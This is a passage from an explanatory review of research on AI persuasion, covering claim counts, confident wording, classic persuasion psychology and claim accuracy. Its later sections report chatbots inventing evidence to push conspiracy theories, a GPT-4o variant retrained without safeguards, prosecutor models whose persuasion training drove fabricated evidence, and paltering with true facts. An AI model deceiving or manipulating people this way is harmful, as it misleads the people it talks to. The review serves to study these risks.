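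The estimate of c was −0.9 points (95% interval −3.0 to 1.1) without the constrained AI and +1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0) with it. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, which is consistent with claims explaining most or all of the AI's lead. However, the first interval is also consistent with a lead of up to 3 points that is unrelated to claims.

The first estimate also relies heavily on the formula. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 claims and a typical debater's about 3, so there must have been few human and AI conversations with similar counts to compare. The regression mostly had to estimate how persuasive a human would be with 37 claims by extending the line upwards. If the true relationship flattens out sooner than a logarithm does, the regression overstates how much of the AI's lead comes from making more claims.

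The constrained AI partly fills the gap in claim counts between the human persuaders and the unconstrained AI, so the comparison relies less on extrapolation. Adding it moved the estimate by 2.3 points in the humans' favour, and people now appeared slightly more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims.

The regression also uses individual conversations, in which participants influence how many claims they hear. If people who were easier to persuade stayed longer and heard more claims, b is too high, and the claim count again appears to explain more of the lead than it does.

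### Comparing the claims with the points

The figures from the second experiment allow a more direct check. In the 2025 study, the newer version of GPT-4o gained about 2.3 points for each doubling of its claim count. For each of the four comparisons, the "predicted" figure in the table is the number of doublings multiplied by 2.3.

| Comparison | Claims | Doublings | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
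|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters over uncoached debaters | 4.6 and 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| AI over coached debaters | 37 and 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| AI over constrained AI | 37 and 12 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI over coached debaters | 12 and 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

Limiting the AI reduced its persuasive effect by almost exactly the amount that its drop in claims predicts. Based on claim counts, the constrained AI should also have beaten the coached debaters by about 3 points, but it didn't. As a result, the unconstrained AI's lead over the debaters was also smaller than its far higher claim count predicts.

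The straight-line rate of 0.30 points per claim doesn't solve the problem. It predicts that the constrained AI would beat the coached debaters by 2.2 points and that the unconstrained AI would beat them by 9.7 points, more than twice its actual lead.

One possible explanation is that doubling the number of claims does add about 2.3 points, and that debaters have some other advantage that adds about 3 points. They may choose facts that answer the participant's objection, or come across as more sincere. If so, people are better persuaders than AI systems in every respect except the number of facts they supply, and the AI wins because it supplies so many.

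Alternatively, claims may matter less, and the limits may have made the AI less persuasive in other ways too. If claims alone explain the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 1.4 points. Making fewer claims would then account for 2.2 points of the constrained AI's loss, and the remaining 1.9 points would come from something else, such as the long waits or the lack of room for explanation. That 1.9-point loss would cancel out the lead that its extra claims should have given it over the debaters.

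The experiment can't show which of these is right, because the limits changed message length, delay and the number of claims all at once. A language model that must write 51 words drops facts, but it may also leave out the reasoning that connects a fact to the policy, or its response to the participant's own point. The conspiracy experiments suggest that these omissions could matter, since chatbots lost much of their effect when they could neither use facts nor rebut people's reasons.

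Researchers could separate these factors by varying them one at a time. An AI that writes messages of normal length but waits 92 seconds before sending them would show the effect of delay. An AI that replies immediately and at length, but makes only five claims per conversation, would show the effect of claim count. If the second AI still beat the debaters by 4 points, claim count couldn't explain the AI's lead.

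### Confident wording as a rival explanation

In February 2025, another group of researchers compared AI with paid human persuaders and arrived at a different explanation. Americans took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a chat partner tried to steer them towards an answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers won £10 bonuses.

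Quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The gap was larger when the partner argued for the wrong answer (45.7% with Claude and 35.4% with a human) than for the right one (88.6% and 85.1%).

The researchers then looked for features of the messages that might explain the gap. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Only the words of complete certainty passed the researchers' test for a mediator. Claude used them more often, and quiz takers were more likely to follow a partner who used them.

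In the analysis that included all the features together, words of certainty accounted for only 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 8 points, or 18%. The number of words accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, or 61%, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could easily have had no effect. The analysis therefore gives firm evidence that confident wording accounted for a small part of the lead, while length may have accounted for much more.

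The researchers didn't count factual claims, so their results can't show whether confidence explains persuasion better than claims do. They also didn't vary the wording at random, and they acknowledge that words such as "definitely" may simply be more common in messages that are better in other ways.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gives another reason for caution. DeepSeek used words of certainty even more often than Claude, but overall it was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment. Confident wording seems to have made its messages more persuasive, but something else in them seems to have offset that effect.

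The UK experiments provide some evidence against this account. They limited the length and timing of the constrained AI's messages, but a short, slow message can be just as confident as a long, fast one. If the AI had led mainly because it sounded confident, it should have kept much of its lead over the coached debaters under these limits, but it kept none. This isn't decisive, because brevity may also have changed the model's tone. World-class debaters also presumably sound confident themselves, so confidence could give an AI an advantage over ordinary people but not over them.

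The two tasks also differ in ways that would make confidence matter more in the quiz. One quiz question was which civilization had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh". The Shiamesh never existed, so a quiz taker who didn't know this had little to judge by except how sure the partner sounded. The question also had a single right answer, which one relevant fact could settle. Someone deciding whether to raise the pension age has many considerations to weigh, and a persuader can keep supplying facts about them.

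The explanations also overlap. "Casualties fell by 30% within three years" is a fact-checkable claim and sounds certain, unlike "I think it probably helped a bit." Replacing vague, hedged remarks with exact figures would therefore raise both the claim count and the impression of confidence, so the conditions with the most claims may also have sounded the most confident.

A third possible explanation is that people defer to a partner they recognize as an AI because they expect it to know more. This would explain why the constrained AI, which seemed more human, was less persuasive. The quiz provides some evidence against this explanation. About half of the people with a human partner wrongly believed it was an AI, and they were no more likely to follow their partner's advice than those who guessed correctly. The comparison included only about 320 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

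## What did earlier research find about adding arguments and evidence?

By the 1970s, psychologists were varying the number of arguments in persuasive messages. Most of their experiments were small, and the participants were often students. But the researchers usually randomly assigned how many arguments each participant received, whereas the chatbot studies mostly counted claims after the conversation.

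Several fact-checkable claims can support a single argument. "Charging drivers reduces traffic" is one argument for a road charge. Figures from London, Stockholm and Milan would add three claims supporting it, but no new argument. A chatbot that makes 37 claims may therefore offer only five or six arguments.

### Weighing arguments or counting them

The best-known theory of when arguments persuade is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message and comparing them with what one already knows. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains that this takes both motivation and ability. For example, people have little reason to study the case for a tax change that won't cost them anything, and those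 who know nothing about tax may be unable to judge it.

When people think carefully, they are persuaded by good arguments and put off by bad ones. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. On the peripheral route, people lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments, so they rely on cues instead. A cue is anything that makes a position seem right to people even if they haven't examined the reasons for it, such as an expert or likeable speaker or a large number of arguments. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

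Petty and Cacioppo describe an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about health might study the items about tar and form a lasting preference. A teenager who doesn't smoke might briefly think better of the brand just because the list is long. Both see the same 20 reasons, so you can't tell from the number of reasons whether a reader was persuaded by their content or by the length of the list.

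In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the theory by giving students strong or weak arguments for a proposal from a source with high or low expertise. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the proposal would affect, while the source's expertise mattered more to the others. The theory also predicts that opinions formed on the central route last longer and better withstand opposing arguments.

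Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division of persuasion into two routes. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use whatever evidence they are motivated and able to process. Someone who thinks "she knows nine reasons, so she has probably studied this" is drawing a conclusion from evidence, just as they would from a statistic.

### Three arguments or nine

In the simplest experiments, more arguments are more persuasive. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) asked people to imagine that they were jurors and gave them one, four or seven arguments from each side. According to Catapano's (2023) summary in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, the defendant seemed guiltier when the prosecution made more arguments and less guilty when the defence made more. But jurors are supposed to weigh evidence, so this doesn't show how less attentive people respond.

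Petty and Cacioppo varied attention directly in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read a message arguing that everyone at their university should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some believed the exam might begin the following year, while others believed it was ten years away and wouldn't affect them. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak.

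One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. One weak argument was that requiring such exams only of graduate students was like racial discrimination. The table shows the effect of giving nine arguments instead of three.

| When the exam would begin | Nine strong arguments | Nine weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In ten years | More persuasive than three | More persuasive than three |
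| Next year | More persuasive than three | Less persuasive than three |

Students whom the exam wouldn't affect seem to have treated a longer list of arguments as a sign of a better case, and they found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones. Students who might have to take the exam examined the arguments, so six more weak ones gave them more reasons to object. They found the three strong arguments more persuasive than the nine weak ones.

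Adding strong arguments helped persuade both groups. The groups differed only in their response to weak arguments, so a benefit from adding strong ones doesn't show whether people examined them.

Other experiments on the number of arguments fit the theory less well. Chaiken (1980) had students read two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable person. Six arguments were more persuasive than two only among students who expected to discuss the topic later. The others responded to how likeable the person was, and may have ignored the number of arguments because likeability was a more obvious cue.

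*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* later compared three arguments with nine, all of moderate quality. The experiment made some students more involved by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect on either group, possibly because the mention of an exam made everyone read carefully.

### "Length implies strength"

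Shelly Chaiken, who ran the experiment with two and six arguments, proposed that people judge messages using heuristics, which are simple rules learned from experience. One such rule is "length implies strength". People may come to trust long explanations if good cases have usually come with them.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested this rule with 120 psychology students. They first gave the students two minutes to list what they knew about protecting the environment and another two to list relevant things they had done. They then divided the students into three groups of about 40 by the total number of items each had listed.

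A week or two later, the students read an interview with a supposed biology graduate student who opposed strong environmental protection. He always gave three arguments. These were either strong or weak, and took either about 160 words each or about half that. The students then gave their opinions on a scale from 1 to 15, where higher numbers meant less support for protection and therefore more persuasion. Averaging the published results for each group gives these figures:

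| Items listed beforehand | Long message | Short message | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The long message moved students who had listed little about 1.5 points further than the short one, although both contained the same three arguments. Length made almost no difference to the students who had listed the most, but strong arguments moved them 1.1 points further than weak ones.

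The students who had listed little could tell good arguments from bad, but the strong message didn't persuade them more than the weak one. They rated the strong message at about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak one at about 6.4.

The evidence for the heuristic is weaker than it looks in the table. Length had a significant effect in one group and not in the others, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Each combination of group and message had only 8 to 14 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who list many facts about a subject also tend to care more about it, so their interest, rather than their knowledge, may have protected them from the effect of length.

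The long messages also contained more detail, so the experiment can't show whether students responded to length alone or to the added details. A program that counts fact-checkable claims might find more of them in the long version, even though the number of arguments stayed the same.

### Evidence in support of an argument

Many of a chatbot's claims are evidence for an argument it has already made, so research on evidence may be more relevant than research on the number of arguments. Reinard, in a 1988 review of fifty years of experiments, and O'Keefe, in a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), both concluded that messages generally persuade more when they state their support explicitly. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) compares what persuades people with what theorists of argument consider good practice.

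In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff used a meta-analysis to examine how involvement and knowledge change the effect of supporting information. The results supported two of his hypotheses. He prefers a theory of attention in which people can give a task more mental effort as it becomes more demanding. Under that theory, people may examine arguments and respond to cues at the same time.

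Research on evidence mostly compares messages that include evidence with messages that include less or none, so it is most relevant to the experiments in which chatbots had to argue without facts. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot that has already made 12 claims makes another 25.

### When weaker arguments reduce persuasion

Adding a weak argument can make a strong one less persuasive. Psychologists call this a dilution effect. The term comes from research on how people judge one another, where less relevant information weakens the effect of relevant information.

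People might combine arguments by adding them up or by averaging them. If they add, any argument in favour helps at least a little. If they average, a weak argument can do harm. In the averaging model of the American psychologist Norman Anderson, the opinion people start with counts as one of the things they average:

new opinion = (initial weight × initial opinion + sum of claim values) / (initial weight + number of claims)

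This version gives every claim a weight of one. The value of a claim is the opinion it would support on its own.

Suppose someone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, and their initial opinion has the weight of ten claims (the figures here are invented). Twelve claims worth 70 each move them to (500 + 840) / 22, or 60.9. Another 25 claims worth 70 each move them to 65.7. But if the extra 25 are worth only 58 each, the person ends at 59.4, lower than after the first 12. The weaker claims still favour the policy, but they lower the average because 58 is below the 60.9 the person had already reached.

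A scholarship experiment shows the same pattern. People rated an award of $1,750 for tuition plus $15 for books as less generous than the $1,750 alone, although the people designing the package expected the extra $15 to make it seem more generous. Researchers call this the presenter's paradox, because people add up the value of the parts when they present something but average it when they judge it.

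In *"Top 10" Reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) looked for the paradox in real public campaigns. They showed people a campaign's original ten reasons or only the two or three strongest. The outcomes below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Campaign | Participants | Outcome | Ten reasons | Two or three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 3.90 | 5.36 |
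| Voting | 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 5.54 | 6.25 |

When they showed both smoking lists to another 34 people, 88% expected the list of ten to work better.

A third experiment, about exercise, suggests that dilution depends on careful reading, although only 54 students took part. Among students who said they enjoyed thinking hard, three reasons produced a stronger intention to exercise (4.99) than ten did (3.66). Among those who enjoyed it less, ten did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. These results fit the 1984 exam experiment.

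The exam research gives less clear evidence of dilution. In a pilot for the 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo added three weak arguments to three strong ones. Students whom the exam wouldn't affect found the longer message more persuasive, while those it would affect found it no more persuasive than the strong arguments alone. Weaver and colleagues cite the pilot as an example of weak arguments making a message less persuasive, but Petty and Cacioppo reported only that the weak arguments didn't help persuade the students the exam would affect.

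*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments that show more clearly how weak an added argument must be to make a case less persuasive. Participants in Germany read one strong argument for a project, either alone or after three or four weaker ones. The table orders the comparisons by how strong people found the weaker arguments. Argument strength and support for the project are both measured on scales from 1 to 5.

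| Project | Average strength of lesser arguments | Support with strong argument alone | Support with lesser arguments added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
| Swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.28 |
| Railway line | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.28 |
| Cultural centre | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.34 |
| Health check | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.51 |

Arguments below the middle of the strength scale reduced support, and those above it increased support. For example, telling people they would receive a free video about cholesterol reduced support for the health check, while telling them the check could reduce costs for the health system increased it.

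Obermaier and Koch conclude that people add up moderate arguments but average weak ones. Anderson's averaging formula can explain both results without assuming that people switch methods, because an argument raises the average whenever its value is higher than the reader's current opinion.

Obermaier and Koch's results are harder to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model. They chose local projects that meant little to the participants. Under the model, such readers should have taken a longer list of arguments as a good sign, yet weak arguments still put them off. This may be because people can see without much thought that scratched tiles are a poor reason to renovate a swimming pool.

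### The limit of three

Too many arguments might do harm, even if each one is good. Shu and Carlson (2014) argued this in *When Three Charms but Four Alarms*, a study of advertising claims. According to Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014), three claims made the best impression, and further claims turned interest into scepticism.

Three items feel like a complete set, while a fourth makes people suspect the seller is trying too hard. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* points out that the limit therefore shouldn't apply when people believe the source isn't trying to persuade them. Readers also need enough spare attention to become suspicious.

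*When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the limit, but only among people who weren't picturing the product. The shampoo advertisement described in Write Way Solutions' *These claims create skeptical prospects* never contained more than six claims. In a passage quoted by Sales & Marketing Management, Shu and Carlson argue that scepticism sets in past three claims "regardless of how many claims are presented", but applying their argument to 37 claims goes far beyond what they tested.

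Catapano and two colleagues at Stanford found that extra arguments can have opposite effects that cancel out. In their first experiment, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons for recommending a brand of coffee. The writer seemed to know more about the coffee when the post gave nine reasons, but also seemed more biased. People liked the brand slightly more after nine reasons but were no more interested in trying it.

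The second experiment compared one positive restaurant review with ten by the same person. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, and people's opinion of the restaurant didn't change. The third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten, and both impressions were stronger with two reviews than with one.

The researchers think seeming biased becomes a problem when someone gives more arguments than people expect. Most participants expected only one review per person, so even a second was unusual. People may expect many facts from a chatbot, so a long list might arouse less suspicion. The experiments randomly assigned the number of arguments but not the impressions of expertise and bias, so they give weaker evidence that these impressions caused the effects on persuasion.

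Some researchers had advised people who correct false beliefs to use only a few counterarguments, because too many might strengthen the belief. Ecker and colleagues (2019) tested this advice in *Refutations of Equivocal Claims*, in a setting closer to the conspiracy conversations. They compared two counterarguments with four to six in three experiments. Using four to six reduced belief at least as much as using two, and there was no sign of a backfire.

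They also found that irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce belief, even though people considered them moderately persuasive. If people had simply been counting arguments, the irrelevant ones should have reduced belief too. But six counterarguments is few compared with what a chatbot can produce.

### What this predicts for 5, 12 and 37 claims

The average persuasive conversation in the 2025 UK study contained about 5 claims. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and the unrestricted AI about 37. The table shows what each theory predicts if nothing else changes.

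| Theory | From 5 claims to 12 | From 12 claims to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| People examine the claims | A gain if the new claims are good, a loss if they are weak | The same, though good claims become harder to find |
| People take the number as a cue | A gain, even if the claims are weak | A further gain, if people notice the difference |
| People average the claims | A gain only if the new claims are better than the person's current opinion | A smaller gain, or a loss if the new claims are weaker |
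| People become suspicious after three | No gain, because 5 is already too many | No gain |
| Expertise and bias cancel out | Little or no change | Little or no change, unless people expect many facts from a chatbot |

The first three theories all predict that 37 good claims will be more persuasive than 5, so the UK finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims doesn't show which theory is right. Their predictions differ only for weak claims. Adding weak claims should increase persuasion if people use the number of claims as a cue, and reduce it if people examine or average the claims.

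The closest thing to a natural test is a comparison of Grok-3 with the older GPT-4o. Grok-3 made far more claims but was barely more persuasive. If people had responded mainly to the number of claims, it should have been much more persuasive. If the extra claims were weak, the small gain could be explained by people examining the claims or averaging their strength, but nobody has measured how strong people found the extra claims.

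The limit of three conflicts more directly with the chatbot results, because conditions with far more than three claims were usually the most persuasive. The results may differ because the UK participants weren't told the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But warning people of this made no detectable difference in the first conspiracy experiment, where the chatbot also made far more than three claims.

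A better explanation may be that a claim in an advertisement is usually a separate selling point, such as softer hair, while a chatbot may use 37 claims to support just three arguments. If people count arguments rather than claims, that chatbot would be within the limit. We would then expect a chatbot to become less persuasive when it spreads its facts over many arguments, but not when it adds more facts to the same three.

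## Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Earlier experiments varied how strong an argument was, not whether it was true. A made-up hospital trial that halved waiting times would seem like excellent evidence for a health policy to people who believed it. In the chatbot studies, false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, mainly because people rarely notice which claims are false. Chatbots that make more claims also tend to get more of them wrong, although some make many claims with good accuracy.

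### How accurate the chatbots were

Claims in the 2025 UK study scored an average of 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted 81% of them as accurate. The information prompt lowered accuracy, especially in the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
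| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

With the same prompt, GPT-4.5 was 16 points more accurate in the third experiment than in the second, so comparisons between prompts within an experiment are more reliable than any single accuracy figure.

The extra claims were less accurate than the average claim made with the information prompt. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 27.8 claims per conversation, of which about 17 were accurate at the rates in the table. With the other prompts, it made 9.4 claims, of which about 7 were accurate. The information prompt added about 10 accurate claims and 8 or 9 inaccurate ones, so only 54% of the added claims were accurate. This estimate is rough because the researchers averaged accuracy over conversations rather than over claims.

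The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training show the same pattern. Chatbots in those conversations made roughly 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. Participants in them therefore received about seven times as many false claims as the study average, but also more than three times as many true ones.

Newer models weren't always more accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5's error rate was about 13 points lower than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI released it more than two years earlier. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same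 post-training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate.

### Cause or by-product

Chatbots may be more persuasive because they make more false claims, or they may make more mistakes because they try to cite more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for evidence in two ways.

First, the researchers explicitly told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the standard information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

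This is a weak test because the instruction changed so little. At ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, such a small increase would barely affect average opinion. The result does show that telling this model to lie wasn't an easy way to make it more persuasive.

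The second test compared all the conditions in each experiment, using a regression of this form:

average opinion change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

If the total number of claims stays the same, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so c measures how much more persuasive the inaccurate claim is. c was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, which suggests that inaccurate claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones.

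False claims could still be persuasive despite this result. If c is exactly zero, a false claim changes opinion just as much as a true one. The chatbot's false claims may be a by-product of its search for facts and still contribute to its persuasive effect.

The 2026 comparison with human experts supports this reading. The number of true claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims (R² = 0.89). If only true claims persuaded people, the count of true claims should have been the better predictor. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. However, the researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so the false ones may have differed in other ways, such as being more surprising.

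### Why people don't notice

After each conversation in the 2026 study, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Participants' ratings of how much they learned correlate closely with persuasion, but they don't measure whether what participants learned was true.

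The information prompt may make false claims especially hard to spot, because it calls for facts the participant is unlikely to know. Someone who has never heard of a Danish housing reform can't tell from memory whether it lowered rents.

Experiments with students suggest that people's knowledge helps. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. GPT-4.5 was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

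In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, a chatbot that had been right in the first four persuaded 95% of students, and one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students felt unsure about those fifth questions, and the chatbot was no more successful when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Truth did help when students already had a firm view. The first four conversations used questions they had felt very sure of. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record, it changed the minds of 84% of students when it was right and they were wrong, but it still changed the minds of 57% when it was wrong and they were right.

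In the final test of a third experiment, 420 students received wrong advice on the question they had each answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students talked with the chatbot, while others read a single line stating its answer. The conversations persuaded 42% of students, and the single line persuaded 17%. Much of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot said, rather than from a willingness to accept any answer from an AI.

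The claims made in political conversations are probably like the questions that students felt unsure about. People may hold firm opinions on immigration and still know few of the statistics a chatbot can cite. They are also rarely told afterward which figures were wrong, the kind of feedback that helped the students.

### Why more claims can mean more errors

David Rand, who worked on the 2025 UK study, explained the loss of accuracy to Science News by saying that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and use worse ones. On this account, a model makes few errors while it can draw on the best-known evidence, and more as it moves on to obscure studies and figures it recalls only partly. The low accuracy of GPT-4o's extra claims fits this explanation.

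If Rand is right, accuracy should also be lower when a position has fewer facts in its favour. Science News reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning positions made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This could reflect a difference in the available evidence, but it could also reflect the chatbots' training text or the sources the fact-checking model relied on.

Accuracy may depend on the kind of claim as well as the number. A model is more likely to make a mistake in "a 2019 study of 14 cities found a 23% fall" than in "many cities have tried this", because the first contains several details it could get wrong. Under the information prompt, models are told to make specific claims like the first, so the prompt might lower accuracy even if the total number of claims stayed the same.

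Training for persuasion can add to the problem. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in real London trials from 1674 to 1913. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to convince another language model playing a juror. The training rewarded it almost entirely for raising the juror's estimated probability of voting to convict.

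After training, the models raised the estimate of a juror who started at 10% by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 points for one model and 37 for another. The number of claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more with a sceptical juror than with a neutral one. By the end of training, one model fabricated evidence in nearly every trial with a sceptical juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral one.

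Some of these fabrications were probably mistakes. Wei and colleagues later showed the models their own unsupported claims and asked whether the claims were true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognizing the same fabrications. No people took part, so the experiment shows what this training does to a model that argues, but not how human jurors would respond.

The reward model in the UK study lowered accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, probably because it could only select among candidate replies and couldn't train the persuading model to write new kinds of replies.

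Other evidence suggests that accuracy doesn't have to fall as claims increase. Fine-tuning the UK study's open models on successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without lowering their claim count, perhaps because the training examples left out the weakest models' conversations. Fine-tuning didn't make the chatbots detectably more persuasive.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers stronger evidence. They report that the AI persuaders made many more claims than people did, yet some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A model can therefore make many claims without being less accurate than a person, but this depends heavily on which model is used.

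### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, a chatbot should be much better at arguing people out of a false theory than into one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments, and a July revision added a fourth.

The researchers kept only people who rated their belief in their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

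The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not significant in either experiment, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting the theories.

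Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it. When the chatbot promoted a theory, belief more often rose modestly, as if people had decided that the theory might be true.

People didn't seem to penalize the chatbot for misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information when it promoted the theory. Across all four experiments combined, the July version reports slightly higher ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories, so the preference for the misleading chatbot is not a firm result.

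The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four newer models. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory. Claims count as false if they scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
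| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The share of claims that were false was about half as large for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, but Claude raised belief the most. A comparison of three models that differ in many ways isn't conclusive, but we would expect the opposite ranking if persuasion depended mainly on inventing evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations, and belief fell.

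Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. Here the truth did have an advantage. When the chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, the share rose by only about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with doubtful claims when their reputation is at stake. The study measured only stated intentions, because having people publish the posts would have been unethical.

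### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

In the third conspiracy experiment, with 818 people, the ordinary version of GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence. It had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. This made its case for conspiracy theories much less persuasive but didn't detectably weaken its case against them.

The model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2%, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, which was 64% of its effect without the instruction.

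Costello and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the first group. Combining the two groups gives an overall rise of about 4 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. But weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of that loss, and the model's failure to argue for the theory accounts for roughly 3, so the two seem about equally important.

The comparison is weaker because the researchers ran the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to one of the two instructions. Participants averaged 48 years old in the third experiment and 59 in the second. However, arguments against the theories worked equally well in both, so the second group probably wasn't much easier to persuade in general.

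Even with the instruction, accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, and checking individual claims cannot prevent that. GPT-4o mostly made accurate claims even when it promoted conspiracy theories with permission to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

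Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A chatbot might say, truthfully, that governments have hidden programmes before, and let the reader conclude that they are hiding one now. It might also mention a witness who saw something strange and leave out the ten who didn't.

Paltering also limits what the accuracy figures for political conversations can show. If a chatbot gives 20 correct statistics about the benefits of a policy and none about its drawbacks, a fact-checker will score it at 100%. The listener may still end up with a worse understanding of the policy than someone who heard a balanced account with two wrong dates.

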